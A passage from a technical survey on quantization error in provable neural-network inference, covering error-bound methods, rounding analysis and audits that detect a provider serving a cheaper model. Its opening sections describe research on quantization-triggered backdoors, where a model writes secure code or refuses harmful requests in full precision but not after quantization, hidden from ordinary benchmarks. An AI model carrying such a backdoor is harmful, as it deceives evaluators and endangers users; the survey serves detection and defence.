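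Developers can train a language model to behave well in full precision and badly once quantized, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). One of their coding models, with 3 billion parameters, wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests in full precision but in only 2.8% after a standard 8-bit quantization. Quantization lowered its scores on two programming benchmarks by less than four points, so ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the change.

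Many floating-point models round to the same integers. With a scale of 0.02, every weight between 0.73 and 0.75 becomes 37, so two models that behave differently can have the same quantized version. Egashira and colleagues used unmodified quantization methods, so their quantized weights were a correct rounding of the original, and a proof that they were derived from it would succeed. The two models' outputs were also close on ordinary tasks, but they differed on the tasks the attack targeted.

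These experiments rounded weights to 8 or 4 bits and didn't involve provable networks. With 16-bit weights, the range of values that round to the same integer is about 256 times narrower than with 8-bit weights. This probably makes such behaviour harder to create, but the experiments didn't test it.

Later work has broadened the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended it to GGUF, a family of file formats that people often use to run models on their own computers, and *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes another training method with the same effect. *ReQOR* (2026) covers models that refuse harmful requests in high precision but fulfil them after quantization. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports a defence, a correction to the weights that largely restores secure coding, but a customer who can't see the weights can't tell whether the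 developer applied it.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a model's behaviour before and after quantization instead of auditing only the full-precision version. For provable inference, the most direct solution is to evaluate the quantized network itself. The evaluator publishes the commitment to the network it tested, and customers check every proof against that commitment. A valid proof then shows that an answer came from the network the evaluator tested, so there is no need to argue that the quantized and floating-point models behave alike. The evaluator must make sure that the answers it scored came from the committed network, either by computing the commitment from the weights or by requiring proofs for the test answers.

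### The quantized network as a model in its own right

One reply to these difficulties is that the floating-point model deserves no special status. Developers often train in FP32 and serve in BF16, so the served model is already a rounded version of another. Many providers round further and serve 8-bit or 4-bit versions. If a provider measures the quantized network's accuracy, has its safety evaluated and serves it to customers, the proof is about the model customers use, and none of the four premises is needed.

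This answer works for the claims about a reply and a test score, and for the claim about safety if the evaluators tested the quantized network. It also gives claims of robustness better support. Jia and Rinard suggest quantization as a remedy for the failures they found. If all activations are multiples of one step and all weights are multiples of another, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of the product of the two steps. If that product is 0.001 and the hardware's error is below 0.0005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to make verification sound. A proof of robustness for the quantized network could therefore be exact in principle, although PANDA's isn't.

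Evidence gathered on the floating-point model doesn't automatically carry over to the quantized network. Benchmarks, safety evaluations and published research have to be repeated on the quantized network, or connected to it by evidence that the two networks behave similarly. A provider that advertises the quantized network under the original's name and scores is relying on the full inference from one network to the other. If customers receive text from a BF16 server, a proof about the quantized network covers that text only where the two networks produce the same text.

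## Bounds that hold for every input

If a developer could prove once that the two networks' scores never differ by more than d on any input, anyone could then confirm that the floating-point model makes the same decision as a proved output by checking that the output's margin exceeds 2d. A simple formula gives such a bound for many networks, but for deep ones the bound is usually far too large to use. Methods that analyse the two networks together give tighter bounds and have worked on networks with up to a few thousand neurons.

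### How errors build up from layer to layer

Let f be one layer computed exactly and g its quantized version. The exact network feeds the layer an input x, and the quantized network feeds it a slightly different input x′, at most d away. The difference after the layer then has two parts:

|g(x′) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |g(x′) − f(x′)|.

The term |f(x′) − f(x)| is the old difference after it has passed through the exact layer. If the layer stretches differences by a factor of at most L, called its Lipschitz constant, this term is at most L·d. The term |g(x′) − f(x′)| is the new error from quantizing this layer. If it is at most e, then

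difference after the layer ≤ L·d + e.

For a linear layer, the dot-product bound gives a value for e. Starting from identical inputs, the difference is at most e after one layer, L·e + e after two, and after n layers

e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

With 30 layers and e = 0.001, the result depends almost entirely on L:

| L | Bound after 30 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 |
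| 1.5 | 380 |
| 2 | 1,070,000 |

A bound of a million is valid but useless for scores that differ by ten. It assumes that every layer makes the largest possible error and stretches all earlier errors by its full factor L, which real layers rarely do. Suppose one layer doubles the first activation and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, but because each has L = 2, the bound allows a difference to grow fourfold.

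Cancellation within a layer matters even more. If we measure differences by the largest change in any single activation, L for a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights leading to one output. If each output has 1,000 weights of magnitude 0.03, L is 30. But if the incoming errors are equal in size and random in sign, they mostly cancel, and the typical output error is only about 0.95 times the size of each incoming error. The bound is much larger because it must hold even for the one pattern of signs in which nothing cancels.

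More precision can reduce e, as long as no values are clipped. For L = 2, lowering the bound from a million to 0.03 takes about 25 extra bits, which fit in a 254-bit field but not in a 31-bit one.

Even so, this would only bring the quantized network close to the ideal function. The floating-point model has rounding errors of its own, which more precision in the quantized network would not reduce. Rounding to FP32 can shift a number between 1 and 2 by up to 2^−24. If each of 30 layers adds one such error and L = 2, the bound on the floating-point model's distance from the ideal function is 64. For BF16 it is about four million.

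### What attention and normalization do to L

If the part that a transformer block adds to the residual stream has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the whole block can have a constant of 2, the value that gave a million above.

Normalization divides activations by their root mean square, which shrinks differences when the activations are large but can stretch them a hundredfold when the root mean square is 0.01. A bound for every input has to use the worst case. With a constant of 0.000001 added to the mean square, L can reach 1,000, before counting the layer's learned weights. Mean squares near zero occur in practice, as in the Qwen2.5-7B layer where Yoon and colleagues' 16-bit table failed.

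Attention multiplies activations by one another, so its L depends on how large they are. Suppose a token with a query of 100 attends to two tokens with equal keys and with values of 10 and −10. Both tokens get a weight of one half, and the output is 0. If the first token's key rises by 0.01, its score rises by 1, its weight rises to 0.73 and the output becomes 4.6. The change in the output is 460 times the change in the key. With a query of 1, it would be only 5 times as large. Attention has no finite L if activations can be arbitrarily large. Normalizing them beforehand limits their size, which makes L finite but not small.

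A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to the experts with the highest scores. When two experts are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small error can switch the token from one to the other and change the output by a large amount, so no finite Lipschitz constant L can bound the change.

### Bionetta's theorem

The report on *Bionetta* proves that its quantization error is negligible at high precision, but only for single operations. If the system multiplies two numbers x and y with ρ fractional bits each, the theorem says that the error is at most

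2^(−ρ) · β + 2^(−2ρ), where β = 2 · max(|x|, |y|).

A companion theorem bounds the error of a sum by 2 · 2^(−ρ). Each extra bit roughly halves both bounds. The proofs assume that each integer is within one unit of the exact scaled value and that nothing overflows the field.

The report's example multiplies 0.2 by −0.3 with five fractional bits. The two numbers are stored as the integers 6 and −10, and their product, −60, represents −60/1,024, or about −0.0586. The exact answer is −0.06, so the error is 0.0014, and the theorem's bound is 0.0197.

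The theorem doesn't bound the error in the output of a layer or a network. A neuron adds up many products, so its bound must add up their errors. From the second layer on, the inputs also carry errors from earlier layers, which can exceed one unit, so the theorem's assumption no longer holds. Allowing for larger incoming errors gives L·d + e again. The theorem also doesn't cover the steps in which Bionetta drops surplus digits.

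### Following the difference instead of the two outputs

Subtracting the output ranges of two networks gives a poor bound on their difference, even when the networks are nearly the same, because it ignores the fact that both receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x for x between −1 and 1. The outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1.

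For the same reason, two leading verification tools failed to show that a network is equivalent to an exact copy of itself, which ReluDiff does in less than a second. One tool couldn't do it at all, and the other ran out of time after several hours.

ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart and calculates a range for the difference between them. If the weights are w and w′ and the inputs are x and x + δ, the difference between the products is

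w′(x + δ) − wx = w′δ + (w′ − w)x,

which is small when the weights and inputs are close. If a ReLU is certainly active in both networks, the difference passes through unchanged, and if it is certainly inactive in both, the difference disappears. When ReluDiff can't tell, it uses a wider range that covers every possibility. If the final range is too wide, it splits the set of inputs into smaller parts and tries again, choosing the split that is likely to tighten the result most.

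The tests rounded the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point and did not round the activations, a milder change than converting a whole network to integers. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 bounds, and neither of the other tools proved more than 413.

The largest network classified handwritten digits and had 4,096 hidden neurons. For each of 100 test images, Paulsen and colleagues let every pixel vary by up to 3 of its 255 grey levels and used ReluDiff to try to prove that no score changed by 1 or more. The scores typically lay between −10 and 10. ReluDiff succeeded for 22 images and reached no verdict on the other 78 within 30 minutes each. On a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, it succeeded for all 100 images in a total of 78 seconds.

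These results cover only small neighbourhoods of test images. Splitting works better when there are few inputs. Networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid collisions, have only five inputs, and ReluDiff proved 123 of 142 bounds for them over much larger ranges. Each bound required the two networks' scores, which run from −0.5 to 0.5, to differ by less than 0.05.

ReluDiff often has to replace a formula in terms of the inputs with plain numbers, which loses information. *NeuroDiff* (2020) uses finer approximations to keep more of it. In its worked example, analysing the two networks separately puts the difference between −21.83 and 21.12, while ReluDiff narrows the range to between −3.11 and 2.56.

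QEBVerif, a 2023 tool by Yedi Zhang, Fu Song and Jun Sun, applies the approach to networks whose weights and activations are both quantized, which is closer to what a proof has to cover. It first calculates ranges for the differences between the two networks, layer by layer. If these ranges are inconclusive, it turns the comparison into an exact optimization problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver.

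### CoMPAQt: bounding the decision

Two networks' scores can differ considerably without changing the decision, so *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) bounds the quantized network's margin on inputs where the decisions differ. For each class c, the paper's system, CoMPAQt, looks for d_c, the largest margin with which the quantized network chooses c on any input that the floating-point network assigns to another class. Whenever the quantized network chooses c with a margin above d_c, the floating-point network must choose c too.

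A small example shows how rounding can make the two networks disagree. A neuron computes 0.9x − 0.63 as the score for class 1, and the score for class 2 is 0.01. At x = 0.7 the neuron gives 0, so the floating-point network chooses class 2. With 4 bits and a step of 1/15, the weight becomes 14/15 and the input 11/15. The neuron then gives 0.054, which rounds to 1/15, or 0.067, so the quantized network chooses class 1. Its margin over class 2 is 0.057, so d_c for class 1 is at least that large.

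CoMPAQt finds d_c by mixed-integer linear programming, which maximizes a quantity under linear constraints when some variables can only be 0 or 1. An ordinary ReLU needs one such variable, to record whether it is active. Describing an 8-bit ReLU exactly would take ten, eight for the rounding and two for the clipping. CoMPAQt allows the rounded value to lie anywhere within half a step of the exact one, which reduces the number of these variables to at most two. The solution may then include values that the real network can't produce, so the bound can be too high but not too low.

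CoMPAQt adds limits on the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons. In one 16-bit network, these limits reduced the average bound from 5.54 to 0.23.

The bounds cover every possible input, including images that look like noise, and this restricts the method to small networks. The largest fully connected classifiers had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the convolutional ones had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The solver had up to 1.5 hours for each main optimization. The results below are for scales wide enough to avoid clipping:

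| Network | Bits | Average d_c | Same decision on test set | Guaranteed same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2 × 50 neurons | 8 | 1.47 | 98.69% | 64.05% |
| Income, 2 × 50 neurons | 12 | 0.11 | 99.94% | 96.27% |
| Income, 2 × 50 neurons | 16 | 0.007 | 99.99% | 99.67% |
| Digits, 2 × 50 neurons | 8 | 1.85 | 98.66% | 13.95% |
| Digits, 2 × 50 neurons | 12 | 0.16 | 99.91% | 90.98% |
| Digits, 2 × 50 neurons | 16 | 0.012 | 99.99% | 99.42% |
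| Digits, convolutional | 8 | 6.80 | 99.03% | 15.0% |
| Digits, convolutional | 12 | 0.44 | 99.92% | 94.86% |
| Digits, convolutional | 16 | 0.027 | 99.99% | 99.62% |

At 8 bits, the quantized and floating-point versions of the fully connected digit networks agree on almost every test image, but the bound guarantees agreement for only one image in seven. At 16 bits, it guarantees agreement for nearly all of them. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the quantization step, which becomes 16 times smaller with every four added bits.

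Clipping breaks this pattern. For a network that predicts credit defaults, the average d_c at 16 bits was 0.005 without clipping. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen cut the range of the activations to 80%, the average rose to 0.23, close to the 0.29 at 12 bits.

### Detecting and correcting inconsistent decisions

CoMPAQt uses the bounds while the network is running. It runs the 8-bit network first and accepts the answer if the margin exceeds that network's bound, d_c. If not, it moves to a more precise version whose bound is below the current margin. Suppose the bounds at 8, 12 and 16 bits are 10, 5 and 1, and the 8-bit network's margin is 2. CoMPAQt skips the 12-bit network, because a margin of about 2 would also be below its bound of 5, and runs the 16-bit one. If no quantized network passes its test, CoMPAQt runs the floating-point network. The final decision therefore always matches the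 floating-point network's, and on average the multiplications take about a quarter as much computation.

Another version replaces the more precise networks with extra 8-bit, 12-bit or 16-bit networks trained from different random starting points. Its guarantee is weaker because, if the second network passes the test, the decision matches that network's floating-point original, which may disagree with the first network's original.

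Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tested the scheme on collision avoidance. They trained five networks, each with two hidden layers of 25 neurons, to imitate the ACAS Xu networks. They simulated 10,000 300-second encounters, with one steering decision per second. Each decision changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next input, much as one changed token alters the rest of a language model's reply.

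| Networks | Average difference from the floating-point path |
|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1,295,527 feet |
| 8-bit | 72,104 feet |
| 12-bit | 18,202 feet |
| 16-bit | 4,669 feet |
| CoMPAQt's combination | 0 |

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe the 8-bit result as paths over 13 miles apart. The reported distances may be sums of the separation at every second, in which case the 8-bit paths were about 240 feet apart on average. They probably aren't separations at a single moment, because two flights from the same point could only end up 1.3 million feet apart after 300 seconds if the aircraft flew in opposite directions, each at about twice the speed of sound. A different path also isn't necessarily dangerous. In the one encounter the paper shows in detail, the 8-bit networks kept the aircraft a safe distance apart, while the 4-bit networks brought them within 500 feet of each other.

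In principle, a proof of inference could use the same test. The developer would publish d_c for each class, and the prover would show that the quantized network's margin exceeds it, which takes only a few extra comparisons. A customer who can't see the weights would still need a reason to trust the published bounds. When the test fails, the prover could switch to a more precise integer network. Switching to the floating-point network would require proving floating-point arithmetic.

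The guarantee also has two gaps. First, CoMPAQt's quantized networks keep biases and sums in floating point, so they differ slightly from the networks a proof would cover. Second, CoMPAQt extends MIPVerify, which treats the original network as if it computed with exact real numbers, an assumption that Jia and Rinard exploited. CoMPAQt therefore guarantees agreement with the ideal function, and a floating-point program could still decide differently when a score is very close to the boundary.

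### Layer-wise bounds for GPTQ and Qronos

Language models are far too large for these methods, but recent work gives error bounds for the algorithms that quantize their weights. GPTQ, also called OPTQ, is one of the most widely used of these algorithms. It rounds one weight at a time and adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to compensate for the error.

Suppose a neuron has two weights of 0.4, the quantization step is 1, and both inputs are always 1 in the calibration data. The exact output is 0.8. Rounding each weight separately gives 0 and 0, so the output is 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second to 0.8 to compensate, and rounds that to 1. The output is then 1, which reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.2.

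Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, bound the error that remains. Let X be the table of calibration inputs, with one row per sample and one column for each of the layer's N inputs. Let w be the original weights of one neuron, q the rounded ones and s the step. The neuron's outputs on the calibration data are Xw before rounding and Xq after it, and

‖Xw − Xq‖ ≤ (s/2) · √(‖X‖² + Nλ).

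Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in X, and λ is a small constant that keeps the algorithm stable. The bound is this small because GPTQ adjusts later weights to cancel as much of each rounding error as possible. The leftover errors are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem the square of the total error is the sum of their squares. If all N inputs are always equal, as in the example, and λ is negligible, the bound is √N times smaller than for separate rounding, or 64 times smaller with 4,096 inputs.

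*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar bound by a different method. It proves that GPTQ, run from the last weight to the first, is the same as László Babai's 1986 algorithm for finding a nearby point on a many-dimensional grid. Babai's error bound therefore applies to GPTQ, and it is tight, meaning that some weights reach it. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, the expected squared error is a third of the maximum. The bound fails if any weight is clipped, so the paper also proposes formats that store unusually large weights without clipping them.

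A bound on the total error can still allow a large error in a single output, which may be enough to change a model's top token. Zhang and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary GPTQ makes a single error that grows in proportion to √N. They also show that for a version that rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average, the largest error grows only with √(log N), with high probability.

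Qronos, a newer algorithm, also corrects for errors from earlier layers. Let X̃ be the layer's inputs in the partly quantized network. GPTQ's error bound then includes the whole inherited difference, Xw − X̃w, which corresponds to L·d in the propagation bound, and the new rounding error, which corresponds to e. Qronos adjusts the weights to cancel much of the inherited difference, so only the part that it can't cancel remains in the bound.

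All these results apply to one layer and the calibration data. Bounding the network's output for every input requires several more steps.

The first is to cover other inputs. In the example above, an input of 1 and −1 gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 with the original weights. Separate rounding also gives 0, but GPTQ's weights of 0 and 1 give −1. GPTQ did better on the calibration data by allowing larger errors elsewhere. The general bounds have the same trade-off. On an unseen input z, the error is at most ‖z‖ · ‖w − q‖, so the bound depends on how far the weights have moved. For the usual choice of λ, 1% of ‖X‖²/N, Zhang and colleagues' bound on ‖w − q‖ is about ten times the bound for separate rounding. This makes a guarantee for every input about ten times weaker with GPTQ, even though GPTQ usually works better on realistic text. The average error on new text can stay small if the calibration data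 resemble it, but a small average doesn't limit the error on every input.

Both papers analyse the rounding of weights, but a full bound also has to cover everything else that the quantized network rounds.

Finally, the bounds for individual layers must be combined into one for the whole network. Zhang and colleagues note that this is possible for simple networks whose nonlinear functions have a finite Lipschitz constant, and the combined bound again contains powers of L. They expect that the analysis can be extended to transformers but leave this to future work, and they describe guarantees for perplexity or accuracy as an open problem.

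## Bounds for one input or for a typical input

A bound for every possible input must cover inputs that nobody will ever send. Two narrower guarantees are easier to get. A customer with one proof needs a guarantee only for the input in that proof, and a provider may only need to know that the floating-point and quantized networks agree on most of the inputs its customers send.

### The margin rule

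The floating-point and quantized networks give the same answer if each score differs between them by less than half the quantized network's margin, which is the gap between its two best scores. The floating-point score for the quantized network's answer is then above the midpoint of that gap, and every other floating-point score is below it.

The rule is stricter than necessary when the scores share an error. If rounding raises every score by 1, the choice doesn't change, however small the margin is. Shared error cancels when we bound the error in the gap between two scores instead of in each score.

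Some networks have a single output and decide by its sign. That output is compared with zero, which has no error, so the sign is safe if the error is smaller than the size of the output, rather than half of it. The neuron with weights 0.40 and −0.80 and inputs 1.25 and 0.60 has an exact sum of 0.02. With 4 fractional bits, it gives −0.039 with an error bound of 0.097, so the exact sum lies between −0.136 and 0.058 and could be positive or negative. With 8 bits, it gives 0.0163 with a bound of 0.0060, so the exact sum lies between 0.0103 and 0.0223 and must be positive.

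### Carrying an error bound through the computation

The same calculation can continue through a whole network. Each quantized activation x̂ᵢ carries a number dᵢ that limits its distance from the exact value. For a neuron with quantized weights ŵᵢ and weight step s, the limit on the output is

d = Σᵢ [|ŵᵢ| · dᵢ + |x̂ᵢ| · s/2 + dᵢ · s/2] + r,

where r is the largest error from rescaling the sum. Numerical analysts call this a running error bound.

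With 8 fractional bits, rescaling changes the neuron's output to 0.0156 and raises the limit on its error from 0.0060 to 0.0079. If the next layer multiplies the output by exactly 2, the limit doubles to about 0.016. A ReLU can reduce the limit. If the output were −0.05 with a limit of 0.0079, the exact sum would also be negative, so both networks would output zero and the limit would fall to zero.

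A running bound is tighter than a bound for every input because it uses the values that actually occur. If the activations have a root mean square of 10, normalization shrinks differences roughly tenfold, whereas a bound for every input must allow for them growing up to 1,000-fold. If the network clips a value, the running bound adds only the amount clipped.

A customer who can't see the weights or activations can't compute this bound, so the prover would have to prove it too. That would take a second matrix product in each layer, using the absolute values of the weights and always rounding up, and a final comparison to show that the margin is large enough. The proof would then show that, in exact arithmetic, every network whose weights round to the committed integers makes the same decision on this input, because the bound assumes only that each original weight is within half a step of its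 quantized value. To cover the floating-point model as it runs, the bound would also have to include that model's own rounding errors.

No published proof system appears to do this for a whole network, although *Certified but Private* suggests adapting Azkaban's interval analysis to PANDA. Outside cryptography, *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest difference between a network and any quantized version of it with a step size up to a given limit, over a finite set of inputs. It also uses a fast form of the bound during training to produce networks that tolerate quantization better.

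The main obstacle is that a running bound still assumes errors never cancel. In *TAO*, a protocol for settling disputes about floating-point results, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) compute a bound for each operation, such as a matrix product, while the model runs. They don't carry the bounds from one operation to the next because they consider this impractical for deep models. For transformers, the differences they measured between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds.

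Yao and colleagues also searched for small errors, each within the bound for its operation, that together would change a model's prediction to a chosen alternative. They succeeded for 15% to 59% of the alternatives on BERT-large and 6% to 13% on Qwen3-8B, depending on how far the alternative initially trailed the original prediction, but never on the image classifier ResNet-152. No whole-network bound built from these per-operation bounds could rule out the changes they found. The models ran in FP32, and a quantized network with coarser steps would allow larger errors.

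### When rounding errors partly cancel

If n errors of equal size all have the same sign, their sum is n times as large as one of them. If their signs are random, the sum is typically only about √n times as large. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, turned this rule of thumb into a theorem. Let u be the largest relative error of one floating-point operation. For a dot product of n terms, the worst-case error is nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the products' magnitudes. Higham and Mary replace that factor with

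exp(λ√n · u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1,

which is about λ√n · u when that is small. The number λ sets the confidence. The bound fails with probability at most about 2n · exp(−λ²/2).

In half precision, u is 1/2,048. For 4,096 terms, nu is 2, so the worst-case formula, which requires nu < 1, doesn't apply. With λ = 6, the probabilistic factor is 0.21, and the chance of failure is at most about one in 8,000. Even this bound is loose, since in 5,000 single-precision tests on random vectors, Higham and Mary found only one error that exceeded the bound with λ = 1.

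The theorem assumes that the rounding errors are independent and average zero, but not that they follow a particular distribution. The same reasoning applies to the errors that enter a quantized network's exact integer sums. Under these assumptions, for an output with 1,000 weights of magnitude 0.03, the factor falls from 30 in the worst case to 3.8 with λ = 4, and the bound has at most a 0.07% chance of failing.

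A factor of 3.8 per layer would still compound enormously over many layers. The bound grows less if we track the combined size of the random errors, which changes by a factor of only 0.95 in this layer, and apply λ once at the end. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) does this for the sequences of steps inside GPU operations such as normalization and attention. Its tool raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct code on each of two GPUs. These tests covered single operations and did not bound the error of whole networks.

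The assumptions fail in several ways that matter for quantized networks:

- **Errors with a consistent direction.** Higham and Mary added up 100 million non-negative products in single precision. After about a million, the total was so large that many new products were too small to change it, and the errors no longer averaged zero. A circuit that always rounds down has the same problem from the start.
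- **Repeated errors.** Shi gives the example of adding 4,096 copies of a number that BF16 rounds up by 1/512. The total is too high by exactly 8, but a model with independent errors gives a bound of 1.42. Shi's method records that the copies share one error and gives 17.1.
- **Chosen errors.** A developer who wants the two networks to differ can choose weights whose rounding errors reinforce one another.

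For a fixed network and input, ordinary rounding errors aren't random. Probabilistic bounds model them as random, so a bound for a single input is a well-founded estimate, not a guarantee. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) also notes that the errors may not average to zero in practice.

Stochastic rounding makes rounding errors actually random. For example, it rounds 2.3 to 2 with 70% probability and to 3 with 30% probability. Connolly, Higham and Mary prove in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that these errors average zero and satisfy a weaker form of independence that is enough for the theorem. In a proof of inference, the random choices would have to come from a source the prover can't control. Each rounding could also be off by almost a whole step instead of at most half.

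### Near-ties in language models

The margin rule works best when one answer scores far above the others. An image of a dog usually has one suitable label, but a sentence often has several good continuations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that the two most probable tokens of reasoning models often have almost equal probabilities. A reply also contains hundreds of token choices, and each needs a sufficient margin. In a mixture of experts, each choice of experts needs one too.

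*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) studied tokens that changed when the same prompt ran alongside a different number of other prompts. The median gap between the top two scores at these tokens was 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. Under the margin rule, a proof would need every score to be accurate within 0.0625 to settle a token with that gap. Fine-tuning the models for larger margins left the median gap at 0.125 among the tokens that still changed.

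Tightening the error bound reduces the number of unproven positions only in proportion. Suppose 2% of positions have a margin below 0.1 and small margins are evenly spread. An error bound of 0.05 can't guarantee the same token at those positions, which number about ten in a 500-token reply. Four more bits make the bound 16 times smaller, but if unproven positions were independent, almost half of such replies would still contain at least one. Floating-point computation has the same problem. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* found in its tests that FP32 matrix products on different GPUs differed by at most five millionths of the output's scale, which still can't guarantee the same token.

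Near-ties can greatly weaken such guarantees, as an older formula shows. *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) considers a classifier that decides by the sign of z = w · x + b, and bounds the share of inputs on which its fixed-point and floating-point versions disagree. When only the inputs are rounded, with step s, the bound is s²‖w‖²/24 times the average of 1/z². An input with z = 0.001 adds a million to the sum used to compute that average. If inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary and are evenly spread there, the average is infinite and the bound is useless.

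*MarginGate* (2026) makes BF16 replies reproducible by accepting tokens with a large margin and recomputing the others with a slower, deterministic method. Its threshold comes from measurements, not from a proved error bound. A proof system could similarly mark the tokens that fail the margin rule, so a customer would know where the floating-point model might have continued differently.

### Testing a sample of inputs

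To estimate how often the networks disagree, a developer can run both on a random sample. If they disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the networks agree on all 3,000 inputs, the upper limit on their disagreement rate is 0.1%, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no disagreements. Three disagreements in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.26%. Showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 inputs without any disagreement. The calculation does not depend on the networks' structure, so it works for models of any size.

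It does depend on how the developer chooses the inputs:

- The draws must be independent.
- They must come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. A test on English encyclopedia text doesn't cover requests for computer code.
- Nobody may choose the inputs to cause or avoid disagreement. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who tries random inputs will find a disagreement after about 1,000 attempts on average.

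The developer must also finalize both networks before drawing the sample. A test is worthless as evidence if the developer adjusted the quantization scales until the quantized network passed it.

Tokens in the same text share a subject, a style and much of their context, so thousands of tokens from a few texts aren't thousands of independent inputs. Suppose the networks disagree on 5% of tokens in one text out of ten and never in the others, so that the overall rate is 0.5%. A sample of 3,000 tokens from ten texts has a 35% chance of including no difficult texts, and applying the formula would then wrongly put the rate below 0.1%. If the developer counts texts instead, finding no disagreements in ten texts shows only that fewer than about 26% of texts contain one. The 6,531 tokens that Helcig and colleagues compared came from replies to just 15 prompts.

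An average difference also limits how often large differences can occur. If a non-negative quantity averages A, it can be t or more on at most a fraction A/t of inputs. Yoon and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of about 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, so the divergence was 0.1 or more at no more than about 4% of positions in the text they scored. Extending this bound to other text requires the same conditions as extending a result from any other sample.

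### Detecting a substituted model

An audit can use typical differences to detect cheating. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider a provider that promises a language model in BF16 but may secretly serve a smaller model or an 8-bit floating-point (FP8) version. An honest BF16 server also differs slightly from any exact reference, so the audit must distinguish ordinary rounding from cheating.

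The provider first commits to a full-precision reference model. With each reply, it also commits to the scores from which it chose the tokens. An auditor sends requests that look like those of ordinary customers and asks for a proof only after receiving the reply. The proof recomputes the scores with the reference model, using the tokens in the reply so that both computations have the same preceding text at each step, and gives the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities at each token.

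| Promised model | Honest BF16: tokens above 0.1 | FP8: tokens above 0.1 | Smaller model: tokens above 0.1 | FP8 requests flagged | Smaller-model requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested | 2.0–5.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested | 3.0–10.3% | not tested |

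The audit flags a request if too many of its tokens have a large total variation. Guo and colleagues set the two thresholds on separate calibration requests, and the ranges in the table cover three sets of questions. The audit misses most individual FP8 replies, but repeated audits can still catch a provider that cheats. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the audit detects 1% of those, each audited request has a 0.1% chance of catching it. After 3,000 audited requests, the chance of at least one detection is 95%.

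To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues allow three flagged requests in 3,000 each day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, an honest provider would fail on at most one day in ten million. The cheating provider would fail on about one day in three, so it would almost certainly fail within a month.

The false-alarm rate is the weakest part of this argument. No honest request in the tests was flagged, but there were only thousands of them. Seeing no false alarms in 3,000 honest requests would only put the rate below 0.1%, and at 0.1% an honest provider could fail about one day in three. Guo and colleagues get their much lower figure by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest results and extrapolating. They also assume that the provider cheats only to save money, cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't recognize the auditor, so a provider that targeted a few customers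 could go undetected.

The experiments ran the reference model in FP32 inside a secure hardware enclave, which took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference. They did not use cryptographic proofs. If the reference were a quantized network, its own errors would count against an honest provider. Sable's integer function and the BF16 model choose different tokens at about 14% of positions in encyclopedia text, so an honest BF16 server would probably look worse against Sable than an FP8 server does against FP32. An audit of this kind would need a quantized reference much closer to the floating-point model.

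## Proving the floating-point arithmetic itself

Proving the floating-point computation directly would remove the difference between the original model and the one that is proved. This is possible in principle, because equations over a finite field can describe anything a chip does, but it can take hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as proving integer arithmetic. The prover also has to specify the exact floating-point computation, because the same model gives slightly different results on different machines.

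### Why one addition takes so much work

Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 98.7 and 4.56, which it stores as 9.87 × 10¹ and 4.56 × 10⁰. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, set out the steps for binary numbers. In decimal they look like this:

1. Align the numbers by rewriting the smaller one as 0.456 × 10¹. The prover has to show which exponent is larger and that it shifted the digits by exactly the difference.
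2. Add 9.87 and 0.456 to get 10.326.
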